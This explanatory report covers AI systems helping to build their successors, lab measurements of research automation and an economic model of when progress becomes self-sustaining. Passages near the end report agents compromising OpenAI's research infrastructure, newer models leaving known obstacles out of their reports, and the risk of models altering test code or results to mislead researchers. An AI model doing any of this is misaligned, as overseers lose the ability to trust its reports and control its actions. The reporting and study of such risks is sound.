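# Self-improving AI with human engineers in the loop: when it arises and what limits it

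## What a self-improvement loop with people in it is

A self-improvement loop is a development process in which an AI system helps to produce a better one, which then helps to produce the next. The process is called human-in-the-loop self-improvement when people still perform at least one necessary step, such as choosing the goal or approving a change. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the fully autonomous case, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor.

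The companies that make the largest AI models now work with people in the loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company is handing a growing share of its development work to its Claude models but has not reached the autonomous case. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published a month earlier, used the term "recursive self-improvement" more loosely. It reported that Anthropic saw signs of AI speeding up AI research, and it applied the term to that speedup alone.

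### One turn of the cycle

A model such as Claude is a very large set of numbers, which a training program adjusts over a long computation until the model predicts text and carries out tasks well. To get a better model, a laboratory has to change something that goes into that computation, such as the training program, the data, or the design of the network. The table shows the steps in one such change, an attempt to make training cheaper, from the first decision to the finished model.

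| Step | In the example | Where AI can act | Where people can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a goal | Cut the computing cost of training by a tenth | Summarise past results, suggest targets | Decide which problem deserves the time and money |
| Propose a change | Split the work among the chips differently | Suggest candidates | Suggest candidates, or pick from the AI's list |
| Implement it | Rewrite part of the training code | Write and debug the code | Write it, or direct and review |
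| Run the experiment | Train a small model with the old code and with the new | Launch the runs, watch for crashes | Grant computing time, step in when a run fails |
| Judge the result | Check that training got cheaper and the model no worse | Run the tests, score the outputs | Decide which results to trust |
| Integrate it | Merge the new code into the shared codebase | Read the change for bugs and security flaws | Approve or refuse the merge |
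| Train and release the successor | Run the full-scale training with the new code | Monitor the run, test the finished model | Commit the budget, decide on release |

AI can contribute at every step, but the kind of contribution varies considerably. Anthropic compares the range to a career. A junior employee carries out a task that someone else has specified, a more experienced one takes a goal and works out the method, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. Anthropic says Claude is strong at well-specified work, can often find the method itself, and remains well behind people in choosing goals.

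The steps from proposal to judgement can repeat many times without human intervention. For example, Anthropic repeats an exercise with every model it releases. It gives Claude some code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. People only need to set the goal and the measure of success beforehand.

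Nothing in it has changed Claude, however. The larger loop closes only when a change passes review and enters the code that trains the next model, and that model turns out to be better at the work. Many experiments never get that far. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey that has not yet passed peer review, similarly counts repeated optimisation as recursive improvement only if the gains strengthen the capacity to make further gains.

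### How to tell that a successor is better

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In SWE-bench, a common benchmark, a model is given a real open-source codebase and a real bug report, and it succeeds if its code change fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. When models score close to 100 per cent, the benchmark is saturated and no longer shows which model is better. Anthropic reports that models took two years to go from low single digits on SWE-bench to saturation.

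A capability index gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so it can place two models on one scale even if they never took the same test. Its points have no everyday meaning. Cunningham and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. It scores 16 more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. The index doesn't measure how much extra research a laboratory gets from one point.

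A time horizon is measured in hours of human work, however long the model itself takes. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates how long skilled people need for each of a range of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually half the time. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 managed software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of 12 hours two years later. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours still fails about half the tasks of that length. Cunningham and colleagues regard both the index and the time horizon as flawed, but use such measures for want of better ones.

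### Four ideas that people run together

Much of the disagreement about where these loops lead comes from treating four different things as one, and Cunningham and colleagues define each separately.

A system has a *feedback loop* when its outputs later become its inputs. Most technologies arguably have one, and AI has had them for a long time, so we learn very little from finding one in an AI laboratory.

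AI reaches *R&D automatability* when it can, on its own and at equal cost, make technological improvements at least equal to those human researchers make. A laboratory could still employ researchers after that point, either because new working methods spread slowly or because regulation requires it.

*Self-sustaining acceleration* occurs when AI systems are sufficient to keep speeding up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or the computing power for training. The definition allows these inputs as long as they stay constant, so a laboratory with the same thousand researchers every year could in principle meet it, even if all of them were still indispensable. It excludes a laboratory whose progress speeds up only because investors keep paying for more chips.

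Cunningham and colleagues define an *intelligence explosion* strictly, as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. This is a much stronger condition than acceleration, which only requires the growth rate to rise. If capability doubles every 12 months indefinitely, growth is exponential but doesn't accelerate, because the growth rate is constant. If the doublings take 12 months, then 9, then 7.5, and keep shortening towards a floor of 6, progress accelerates, but capability is still finite on any given date. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before (12 months, 6, 3 and so on), infinitely many fit inside 24 months. No physical machine could complete that series, so some real limit would interrupt the growth that the equations describe.

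An intelligence explosion would require accelerating progress, and progress can keep accelerating on its own only if there is a feedback loop. But a feedback loop can exist without acceleration, and progress can accelerate without an explosion. Even if research became fully automatable, progress could still slow down because ideas get harder to find or because AI cannot supply some input that everything else depends on. The outcome depends on how strongly each gain in capability contributes to the next.

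### Engelbart, Good and Yudkowsky

An early version of the idea centred on people. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, produced a study of how computers could make people better at solving complex problems. *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'*, on the website devoted to his work, credits him with a strategy for "bootstrapping the results at scale". He proposed starting with a group of four to six people, who would build tools for whatever kind of programming their own research required. Each tool would help them build the next. The computer serves the group's research in this scheme, and the people and their tools improve together as a working group.

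*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the mathematician I. J. Good, describes a self-improvement loop without people in it. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow, and ultraintelligent machines would design all later ones.

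The claim about design nearly follows from Good's definition, but the explosion does not. Cunningham and colleagues object that the problems designers face may get harder faster than the designers improve. Good's definition also requires a machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity. This excludes a machine that is better than people at writing code but worse at choosing problems, so his argument does not cover the effects of such a machine.

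Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", which he used in 2001 and again in 2008 and may have coined. He called the starting point a "seed AI", according to Salvaggio's sceptical essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). A seed AI gets better at writing the internal functions of an AI, rewrites its own, and is then better at rewriting them too. Yudkowsky defended the idea in a long exchange with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008. According to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the exchange centred on how likely a sudden takeoff was.

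One of Yudkowsky's chapters in the book that collects his exchange with Hanson is titled "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". Engelbart's programmers would have changed nearly everything about how they worked except their own brains, whereas a seed AI would change the part of itself that does the inventing. Yudkowsky later framed the matter as one of "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking ability a system gets back for the thinking it puts into improving itself. This framing replaces Good's certainty with something one could at least try to estimate.

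### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and writes in his own name on Hyperdimensional, proposed a plainer division in November 2026. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. For example, Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, railways carried the materials for further railways, and programmers write software with software. In strong recursion, a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor autonomously. Ball knows of no historical example of strong recursion. Humans do not qualify either, since each generation inherits more knowledge than the last but does not design better brains for its children.

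Ball decides which kind is under way by asking who writes the specifications. METR had just reported that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before on well-specified tasks. He suspects that human researchers very often wrote those specifications, working towards objectives set by managers and executives. He therefore reads the report as good evidence of weak recursion and sees almost no evidence of the strong kind. Ball has a stake in the answer, because the same post argues against banning the use of AI to improve AI, which his employer also does. But his question is fair, because whoever chooses the goal and judges the result is still directing the work, and anyone can check who does that at each step of the development cycle.

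"Weak" is an unfortunate word for it, as Ball partly concedes. He thinks weak recursion could raise AI capabilities faster over the next year or so than anything seen so far. His distinction is about control, while self-sustaining acceleration is about pace, and either can change without the other. Progress at a laboratory full of people might accelerate for years, while a system that designs its successors entirely alone might get half as much improvement each time and eventually stop improving.

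### Three cases

A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. Programmers write many compilers in the same language those compilers translate, so the old version of the compiler builds the new one. Suppose the new version produces programs that run 10 per cent faster. The first build produces these faster programs but runs no faster itself, because the old compiler built it. When this first build compiles the same source code, it produces a compiler that also runs 10 per cent faster. A third pass normally yields an exact copy of the second, so the gains stop until a programmer has another idea. This is a feedback loop and a clear case of weak recursion, but it involves no automated research and does not accelerate.

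In chip design, the gains do carry over from one generation to the next, and have for decades. Engineers lay out new chips with software that runs on earlier chips, and a faster chip lets the software try more layouts in the time available. People still decide what the chip is for, and a factory still has to make it. Better chips alone have not sustained this progress. The industry has also had to keep adding researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found steady progress required ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

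The third case is a coding agent, a model that can run programs and edit files as well as write text. Anthropic says that tens of thousands of training jobs started to crash after a routine upgrade. The engineer who took up the problem gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, until it isolated an obscure debugging flag as the cause. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days.

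A compiler could not have done this, because it cannot look for faults. Claude supplied the method, and the engineer supplied the goal and the access, which makes the episode weak recursion with a large share of the labour automated. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, and the question matters here because the repair improved the company's training process rather than Claude itself. Any model waiting on those jobs, including a successor, could therefore arrive sooner. For the loop to close, that successor would have to handle the next fault better than Claude handled this one. A single incident, selected by the company itself, is no evidence of whether it would.

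## What AI does and what people still do

Claude's two-hour repair was a single case, but OpenAI has tried to measure such work across its research organisation. Its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), sorts its agents' output into Epoch AI's six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. Agents produced more in every phase in August than in January. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. Technical help and the monitoring of training runs have grown notably since then, but high-level planning is still a tiny fraction of the total.

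Agents therefore work at almost every step of the development cycle, but they do little of the goal-setting. An agent can also produce a lot of output without making progress, so its success rate matters more than how much it produces.

### Building and running

According to the November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents working alone in October completed an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

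These averages hide large differences between kinds of work. Three of the figures in the table are from OpenAI's report. The other two, for technical questions and training environments, are from an article about that report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Tasks that agents completed alone |
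|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference and serving code runs a finished model for users. An environment is a set of tasks in which a model practises and receives a score. Agents seem to do best at work that doesn't change the laboratory's systems. A wrong answer to a technical question may waste an hour of someone's time, but new serving code has to fit into a large codebase and keep working. The low figure for environments matters most for a self-improvement loop, because the next model learns in those environments and the laboratory uses them to judge it.

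TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates that, between August and October, agents succeeded at 69 per cent of communication tasks, 58 per cent of analysis tasks and 43 per cent of research infrastructure tasks.

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. If researchers learn to stop assigning tasks the agents can't do, the success rate will rise even if the agents are no better. They may also assign harder work as they come to trust the agents, which would hide some real progress.

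Anthropic reports a higher figure, but it is not comparable with OpenAI's. On the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic staff gave to Claude, the success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude grades the sessions, counting as successes those in which Claude clearly did the job without needing correction. OpenAI groups tasks by how long a person would take, whereas Anthropic groups them by how clearly someone has specified the problem, and an open-ended problem can be quick to solve.

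Researchers now spend part of their day directing several agents at once. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that agents worked 5.7 eight-hour days per OpenAI researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Two thirds of the researchers had four or more agents running at peak times. Agents also now provide some of the help that colleagues used to give. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken down. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them.

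### Optimising against a fixed score

Anthropic asks every new model to speed up the code that trains a small model, an exercise that tests only the middle of the development cycle. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

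Anthropic warns readers not to dwell on the multiple, which depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. It does not describe the speed-up of a real training run, because engineers have presumably already removed the most obvious waste from the code that trains a commercial model. Anthropic considers the comparison between models more informative, since they all start from the same code, and by that standard the improvement in eleven months was very large. The comparison with people is less complete because it covers at most one working day. A person with a month would probably achieve well over a 4-fold speed-up, though perhaps nowhere near 52-fold.

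A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun sets a similar problem. Contestants try to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Many people have contributed to the record, and by April 2026 four of the recent contributions were credited to AI agents.

Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, gave various agents a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. The starting code needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Agents had struggled to come up with new ideas in the company's previous experiments, possibly because they paid too much attention to other contestants' submissions, so this time they had no internet access. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did much better than the other models. They differed from the rest in what experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them, and how they interpreted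 noisy results. Even so, none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and all the winning ingredients resembled ones already in the research literature.

Even a task with a fixed score tests more than coding, because choosing experiments and interpreting noisy results take some judgement. But the task has an agreed goal and a quick way to measure whether a change worked, so an agent can try many changes and keep the ones that help. Laboratories have plenty of work like this, and the resulting improvements can be used in a successor system even if they involve no new ideas.

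### Research problems without a known method

In April 2026 Anthropic published what it calls the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from end to end. Claude worked on an AI safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and studying weak models that supervise strong ones is a way to prepare for that.

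The study measures success between two limits. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does on its own. The ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. Researchers then look for a way to train the strong model under weak supervision that brings it as close to the ceiling as possible, and the score is the share of the gap they recover:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

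Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in roughly a week, while a group of Claude agents recovered 97 per cent. If the floor were 60 per cent correct answers and the ceiling 80 per cent, the researchers would have reached just under 65 per cent and the agents just over 79. The agents worked in parallel, proposing and testing hypotheses and sharing their findings.

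The agents spent far more time on the problem than the people did. They worked for 800 hours in total, while two people on a normal schedule work about 80 hours a week. But the agents' computing cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour, so a laboratory could easily afford the extra time.

The other limitations matter more. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and Anthropic says the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A method found by trying many ideas against one score may depend on details of the small models used in the tests, although Anthropic does not say whether that happened here. An improvement has to work on large models before it can help to build a better successor, and the 97 per cent figure does not measure whether this one does.

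Reproducing published research is a more limited task, and models have become very good at it. In CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. They did much worse on tasks with no published answer to reproduce and no score to improve.

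Kirgis and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They took two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a major AI conference, and gave an agent the central research question of each. The papers were not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote them had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agent's work. R&D World reports that Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents, which had six days, a $3,000 budget for using the model, GPU credits, a Linux machine and open access to the web.

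The agents did all the engineering, but the authors, who graded the work, rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result. Two papers are a small sample, and the authors were comparing a week of an agent's work with months of their own. The agents' budget was also small next to the $18,000 that Anthropic spent, and both companies have released stronger models since July. A repeat with newer models and a larger budget might turn out differently.

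Together, the two studies suggest that scoring matters a great deal. Anthropic's agents could check after each attempt whether they had come closer to the ceiling. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer, and the experts disagreed with them. People therefore still do much of the research even when an agent has complete freedom over its experiments, because someone has usually already done the hard work of turning a vague question into a numerical score.

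### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement on individual decisions. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher's choice sent the session off course for a while. Given only the work up to each of these moments, various Claude models proposed a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

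Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. These results do not show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the comparisons included only moments when the person had made a poor choice. Any sensible alternative therefore had a good chance of winning.

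To check whether the judge was biased, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the person's next move had been strong. The models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of those comparisons, which is some reassurance that the judge does not simply prefer whatever another copy of Claude suggests.

A rough calculation shows how much the selection matters. Suppose that every research decision resembles one of the two samples, that researchers choose badly in a share *p* of all decisions, and that the 20 per cent applies to Mythos Preview. The model would then have the better suggestion in 0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) of cases. If researchers choose badly one time in ten, its suggestion would be better about 24 per cent of the time. For that figure to reach half, they would have to choose badly in about 68 per cent of decisions. Anthropic does not report how often its researchers choose badly,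 but a team that did so two times out of three would make little progress.

Mythos Preview won about 17 more of the 129 moments than Opus 4.5 did. All the models faced the same moments, so the way the moments were selected does not explain the improvement. This is some evidence of better judgement, but nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to guess their results while knowing how the person's choice had turned out.

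The test does support a more modest use of Claude, as a second opinion for a researcher who already suspects that an investigation has gone off course. A researcher who followed every suggestion would often give up a good plan for a worse one.

### OpenAI's research intern and its High rating

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction and can handle some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI based this assessment on its own measurements.

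The definition allows a lot of human help. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. This does not contradict the claim, since an intern works under direction, but it means that "automated" describes the system's ability to do the work, not that it works unsupervised. The headline success rates from November cover tasks of only up to eight hours, so they do not show how often agents finish the multi-day tasks that the definition includes. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects that system to work under human supervision too.

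OpenAI has a separate classification in its *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for tracking capabilities that could lead to severe harm. The framework covers AI self-improvement, along with cybersecurity and biological and chemical risks. OpenAI is concerned that self-improvement could create new challenges for human control. In July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the High threshold for self-improvement.

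That changed with OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside it, does not. Astra is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released to the public. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, quotes the relevant passages, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the same classification. OpenAI's scale has a higher level, Critical, which the company assigns to both models in cybersecurity.

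Mowshowitz lists five tests for this category. In the first, the model receives code and logs from failed experiments at OpenAI and has to identify the cause. In another, it has to write a small program that performs a calculation faster than an existing one on an OpenAI chip and produces the same output. In a third, based on NanoGPT, it has to reduce the time needed to train a small language model. In the remaining two, it has to improve a trained model within a fixed budget and build models that make good predictions on competition data.

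In each of these tests, someone else has chosen the task and defined success, and the model never has to find a research problem worth solving. The High rating is therefore evidence of how well Astra carries out research tasks, but little evidence of whether it could direct a research programme. Mowshowitz does not think the tests give a great picture on their own, but he considers them good enough when combined with experience using the model inside the company.

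Infobae reports that OpenAI asked 28 researchers whether they would rather have its latest internal model or a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. All but one chose the latest model. This is a strong endorsement of the model as an assistant, but it does not show whether anyone would let the model choose the project, because the engineer would have been helping with the researcher's own project.

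OpenAI also publishes its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which could be mistaken for a measure of self-improvement. iXBT reports that OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year on this version since August 2025. Epoch's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. The figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index, so the difference between them is weak evidence that progress has sped up.

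The index shows that OpenAI's models are improving, but not why. More chips, more staff or better data could raise it, as could AI's own contribution. thezvi points out that OpenAI's two newest models, Astra and Sol, score almost the same on it, even though only Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement and several other tests show substantial differences between them.

### Goals, ideas and trust

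OpenAI still describes people as central to its research. They set priorities, decide which ideas and results to pursue, and choose whether to scale up, pause or release a system. On 20 July, for example, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with tighter restrictions. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and adjusts according to its score, on the latest models it intended to release.

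Further restrictions on GPT-6 Astra followed on 7 August. Over the next week, the computing power for Astra-class models in reinforcement learning fell by 59 per cent. Researchers moved their work to other models, which made up for about 85 per cent of the decline, so research in general continued even though people could stop work on a particular model.

People also still supply most of the important ideas, although this has begun to change. OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas behind its recent models had come from. Infobae reports that the researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all of the ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had only started to work well after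 Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

Such accounts depend on memory, and credit for an idea from a conversation is hard to divide. They are still useful, because an idea about pretraining can affect everything a successor learns. One such suggestion might contribute more to the next model than thousands of monitored training runs.

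Research taste is the ability to recognise which problems matter and which approaches are dead ends. Some OpenAI researchers say agents lack it and produce "AI slop", which people have to review closely before scaling it up. One pretraining researcher believed they were still better than agents at telling which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

Anthropic argues that AI's lack of taste may slow progress less than one would expect. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's leading models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, work that Claude does well. Models may also acquire taste later, just as they eventually learned to explain jokes.

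The first part of this argument is persuasive about rare breakthroughs, but incremental work also requires choices. A laboratory can run only some of the experiments its staff and agents propose, and each one uses computing power that another could have used. Anthropic itself reports a rapid increase in new ideas, tools and simulations, far more than it can pursue. As ideas become easier to carry out, choosing well among them matters more, at least until the models get better at choosing.

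Someone also has to decide which results to believe. TechRadar reports that AI work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Agents' own reports of these problems are not always reliable. On most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

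OpenAI's system card discusses a more serious version of the problem, in which a model alters test code or results, or misleads researchers about an experiment. The model's work could look ordinary and cause no immediate harm. But if it got past both automated checks and human reviewers, it could undermine the research and safety measures that OpenAI relies on for later models.

Researchers can guard against this by repeating the important measurements themselves, but that uses some of the time the agents saved. They can also have other agents do the checking, but then they need a reason to trust those agents' reports.

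## When assistance becomes self-amplifying

Agents already save researchers a lot of time, but that alone does not make progress self-amplifying. Each improvement gives the laboratory a better model to do research with, but also uses up one of the easier ideas. If the better model speeds up research more than the harder remaining problems slow it down, progress can keep speeding up with the same staff and computing power. If it helps less, the laboratory needs more of both to keep up its pace.

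Cunningham and colleagues use the economics of innovation to find the threshold at which assistance becomes self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses the mathematics of stability and reaches nearly the same result. A laboratory can cross this threshold while people still do essential work.

### A growth equation with AI in it

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. They apply it to algorithmic efficiency, which they write as A. A doubles when a better training method reaches the same capability with half the computing power. By one simple measure, the time it takes to train a model as good as 2019's GPT-2, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

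Jones's equation relates the rate at which A improves, written Ȧ, to the amount of research labour, L, and the present level of A:

Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here λ sets how much extra labour adds, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, L^λ / A^β. If staff numbers stay constant and β is positive, the growth rate falls as A rises.

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay the same. In Jones's equation, the elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A is the exponent 1 − β. If it is 0.5, doubling A raises Ȧ, the yearly improvement in A, by about 41 per cent. Because A has grown more than Ȧ, the growth rate falls by about 29 per cent. If the elasticity is exactly 1, Ȧ doubles whenever A doubles, and the growth rate stays constant. The growth rate rises with A only when the elasticity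 exceeds 1.

Historical studies of software and AI algorithms put this direct elasticity below 1, as in older industries. But AI adds another route from A to Ȧ. With the same computing power for training, better algorithms produce a more capable model, and a more capable model helps to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues write capability as C. To find the strength of the route through C, they multiply the elasticities along it, and then they add the direct route:

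total elasticity = (Ȧ to A) + (C to A) × (Ȧ to C)

Progress in algorithms accelerates on its own when this total exceeds 1. Suppose the direct elasticity is 0.4, a 1 per cent rise in A raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in capability raises Ȧ by 0.8 per cent. The effect through capability then adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, for a total of 0.8, and growth slows. If models become more useful to researchers, so that a 1 per cent rise in capability raises Ȧ by 1.4 per cent instead, the effect through capability adds 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7. The total is then 1.1, and growth accelerates.

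In both versions of the example, L is constant and above zero, so the researchers may still choose every problem and approve every change. A shortage of their time can slow the loop, because extra capability then adds less to Ȧ.

Anthropic's experience offers some evidence that a laboratory can speed up considerably before its models work alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), which reports on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), notes that human researchers remained in control and that much of the acceleration came from their using AI as an assistant. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view as being that AI cannot yet make the most important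 contributions to training on its own, but that the pace could still increase further. This evidence does not establish that the acceleration is self-sustaining.

The capability in the loop also doesn't have to be general. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. Only the narrow ones enter the condition. Models could therefore get better at optimising training code at an ever faster rate while their usefulness to a hospital or law firm improved no faster than before. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

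### A first estimate

Nobody can measure most of these elasticities directly. To make the problem easier, Cunningham and colleagues combine people, AI agents and computing power for experiments into a single quantity, research effort. Four letters are enough to write the condition:

- d is the direct elasticity of Ȧ to A.
- r is the elasticity of Ȧ to research effort.
- u is the elasticity of research effort to capability.
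- c is the elasticity of capability to A.

The total elasticity exceeds 1 when d + r × u × c > 1. Since d is below 1, one can subtract it from both sides and divide by 1 − d:

(r / (1 − d)) × u × c > 1

The fraction r / (1 − d) is the return to research. It combines how much effort adds with how quickly ideas get harder to find, and past growth rates are enough to estimate it. When algorithmic efficiency (A) grows at a steady rate, growth in effort just offsets the growing difficulty, so the return to research equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that A and effort have both tripled each year, which gives a return of about 1.

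They use the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate c. They define capability as the exponential of the index score, so adding one point always multiplies capability by the same factor. The choice of scale does not affect the final product. Across past models, the score rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, or about 4.5 points per doubling. If doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score as much as doubling compute, c is about 6.5.

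With a return of 1, the product exceeds 1 when the remaining factor, u, is greater than 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra index point must raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. For example, Anthropic would have met the condition if the one-point step from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold uplift from Claude in a survey for the *Claude Mythos Preview* system card, whereas early in 2025 there was no conclusive evidence of any uplift. If the fourfold gain is spread evenly over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, it is about 9 per cent per point, and the product is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or nearly 0.6. A roughly tenfold uplift over the same 16 points would have reached the threshold.

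The 0.6 is uncertain because the return to research depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress, and published estimates vary widely. The table shows the product recalculated for four of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, keeping their other assumptions.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
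| 1.5-fold | Pretraining at small scale | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at the largest scale | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 | 1.2 |

The highest estimate would put the laboratories over the threshold even if nothing else changed. But research effort has probably grown faster than threefold. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort implies a lower return, but outsiders cannot tell how much lower without knowing how much laboratories spend on each input.

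The 6.5 is the best-measured input, but some research finds that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. If better algorithms help mainly as training runs grow, the 6.5 overstates how much capability they will add at a fixed amount of compute.

The estimate of u is the weakest. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for it, and they consider the fourfold uplift very likely an overestimate. The survey also asked about people's own productivity, but labour is only part of research effort, and a laboratory whose engineers write code four times as fast still has to wait for its experiments.

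Both problems suggest that 9 per cent is too high, but it is an average and could hide a recent rise. If the first eight points were worth 3 per cent each and the last eight 15 per cent each, the total uplift would still be about fourfold, and the laboratory would already be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect per point to have grown. In a July note on the paper, they called the calibration very loose and a first draft, and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

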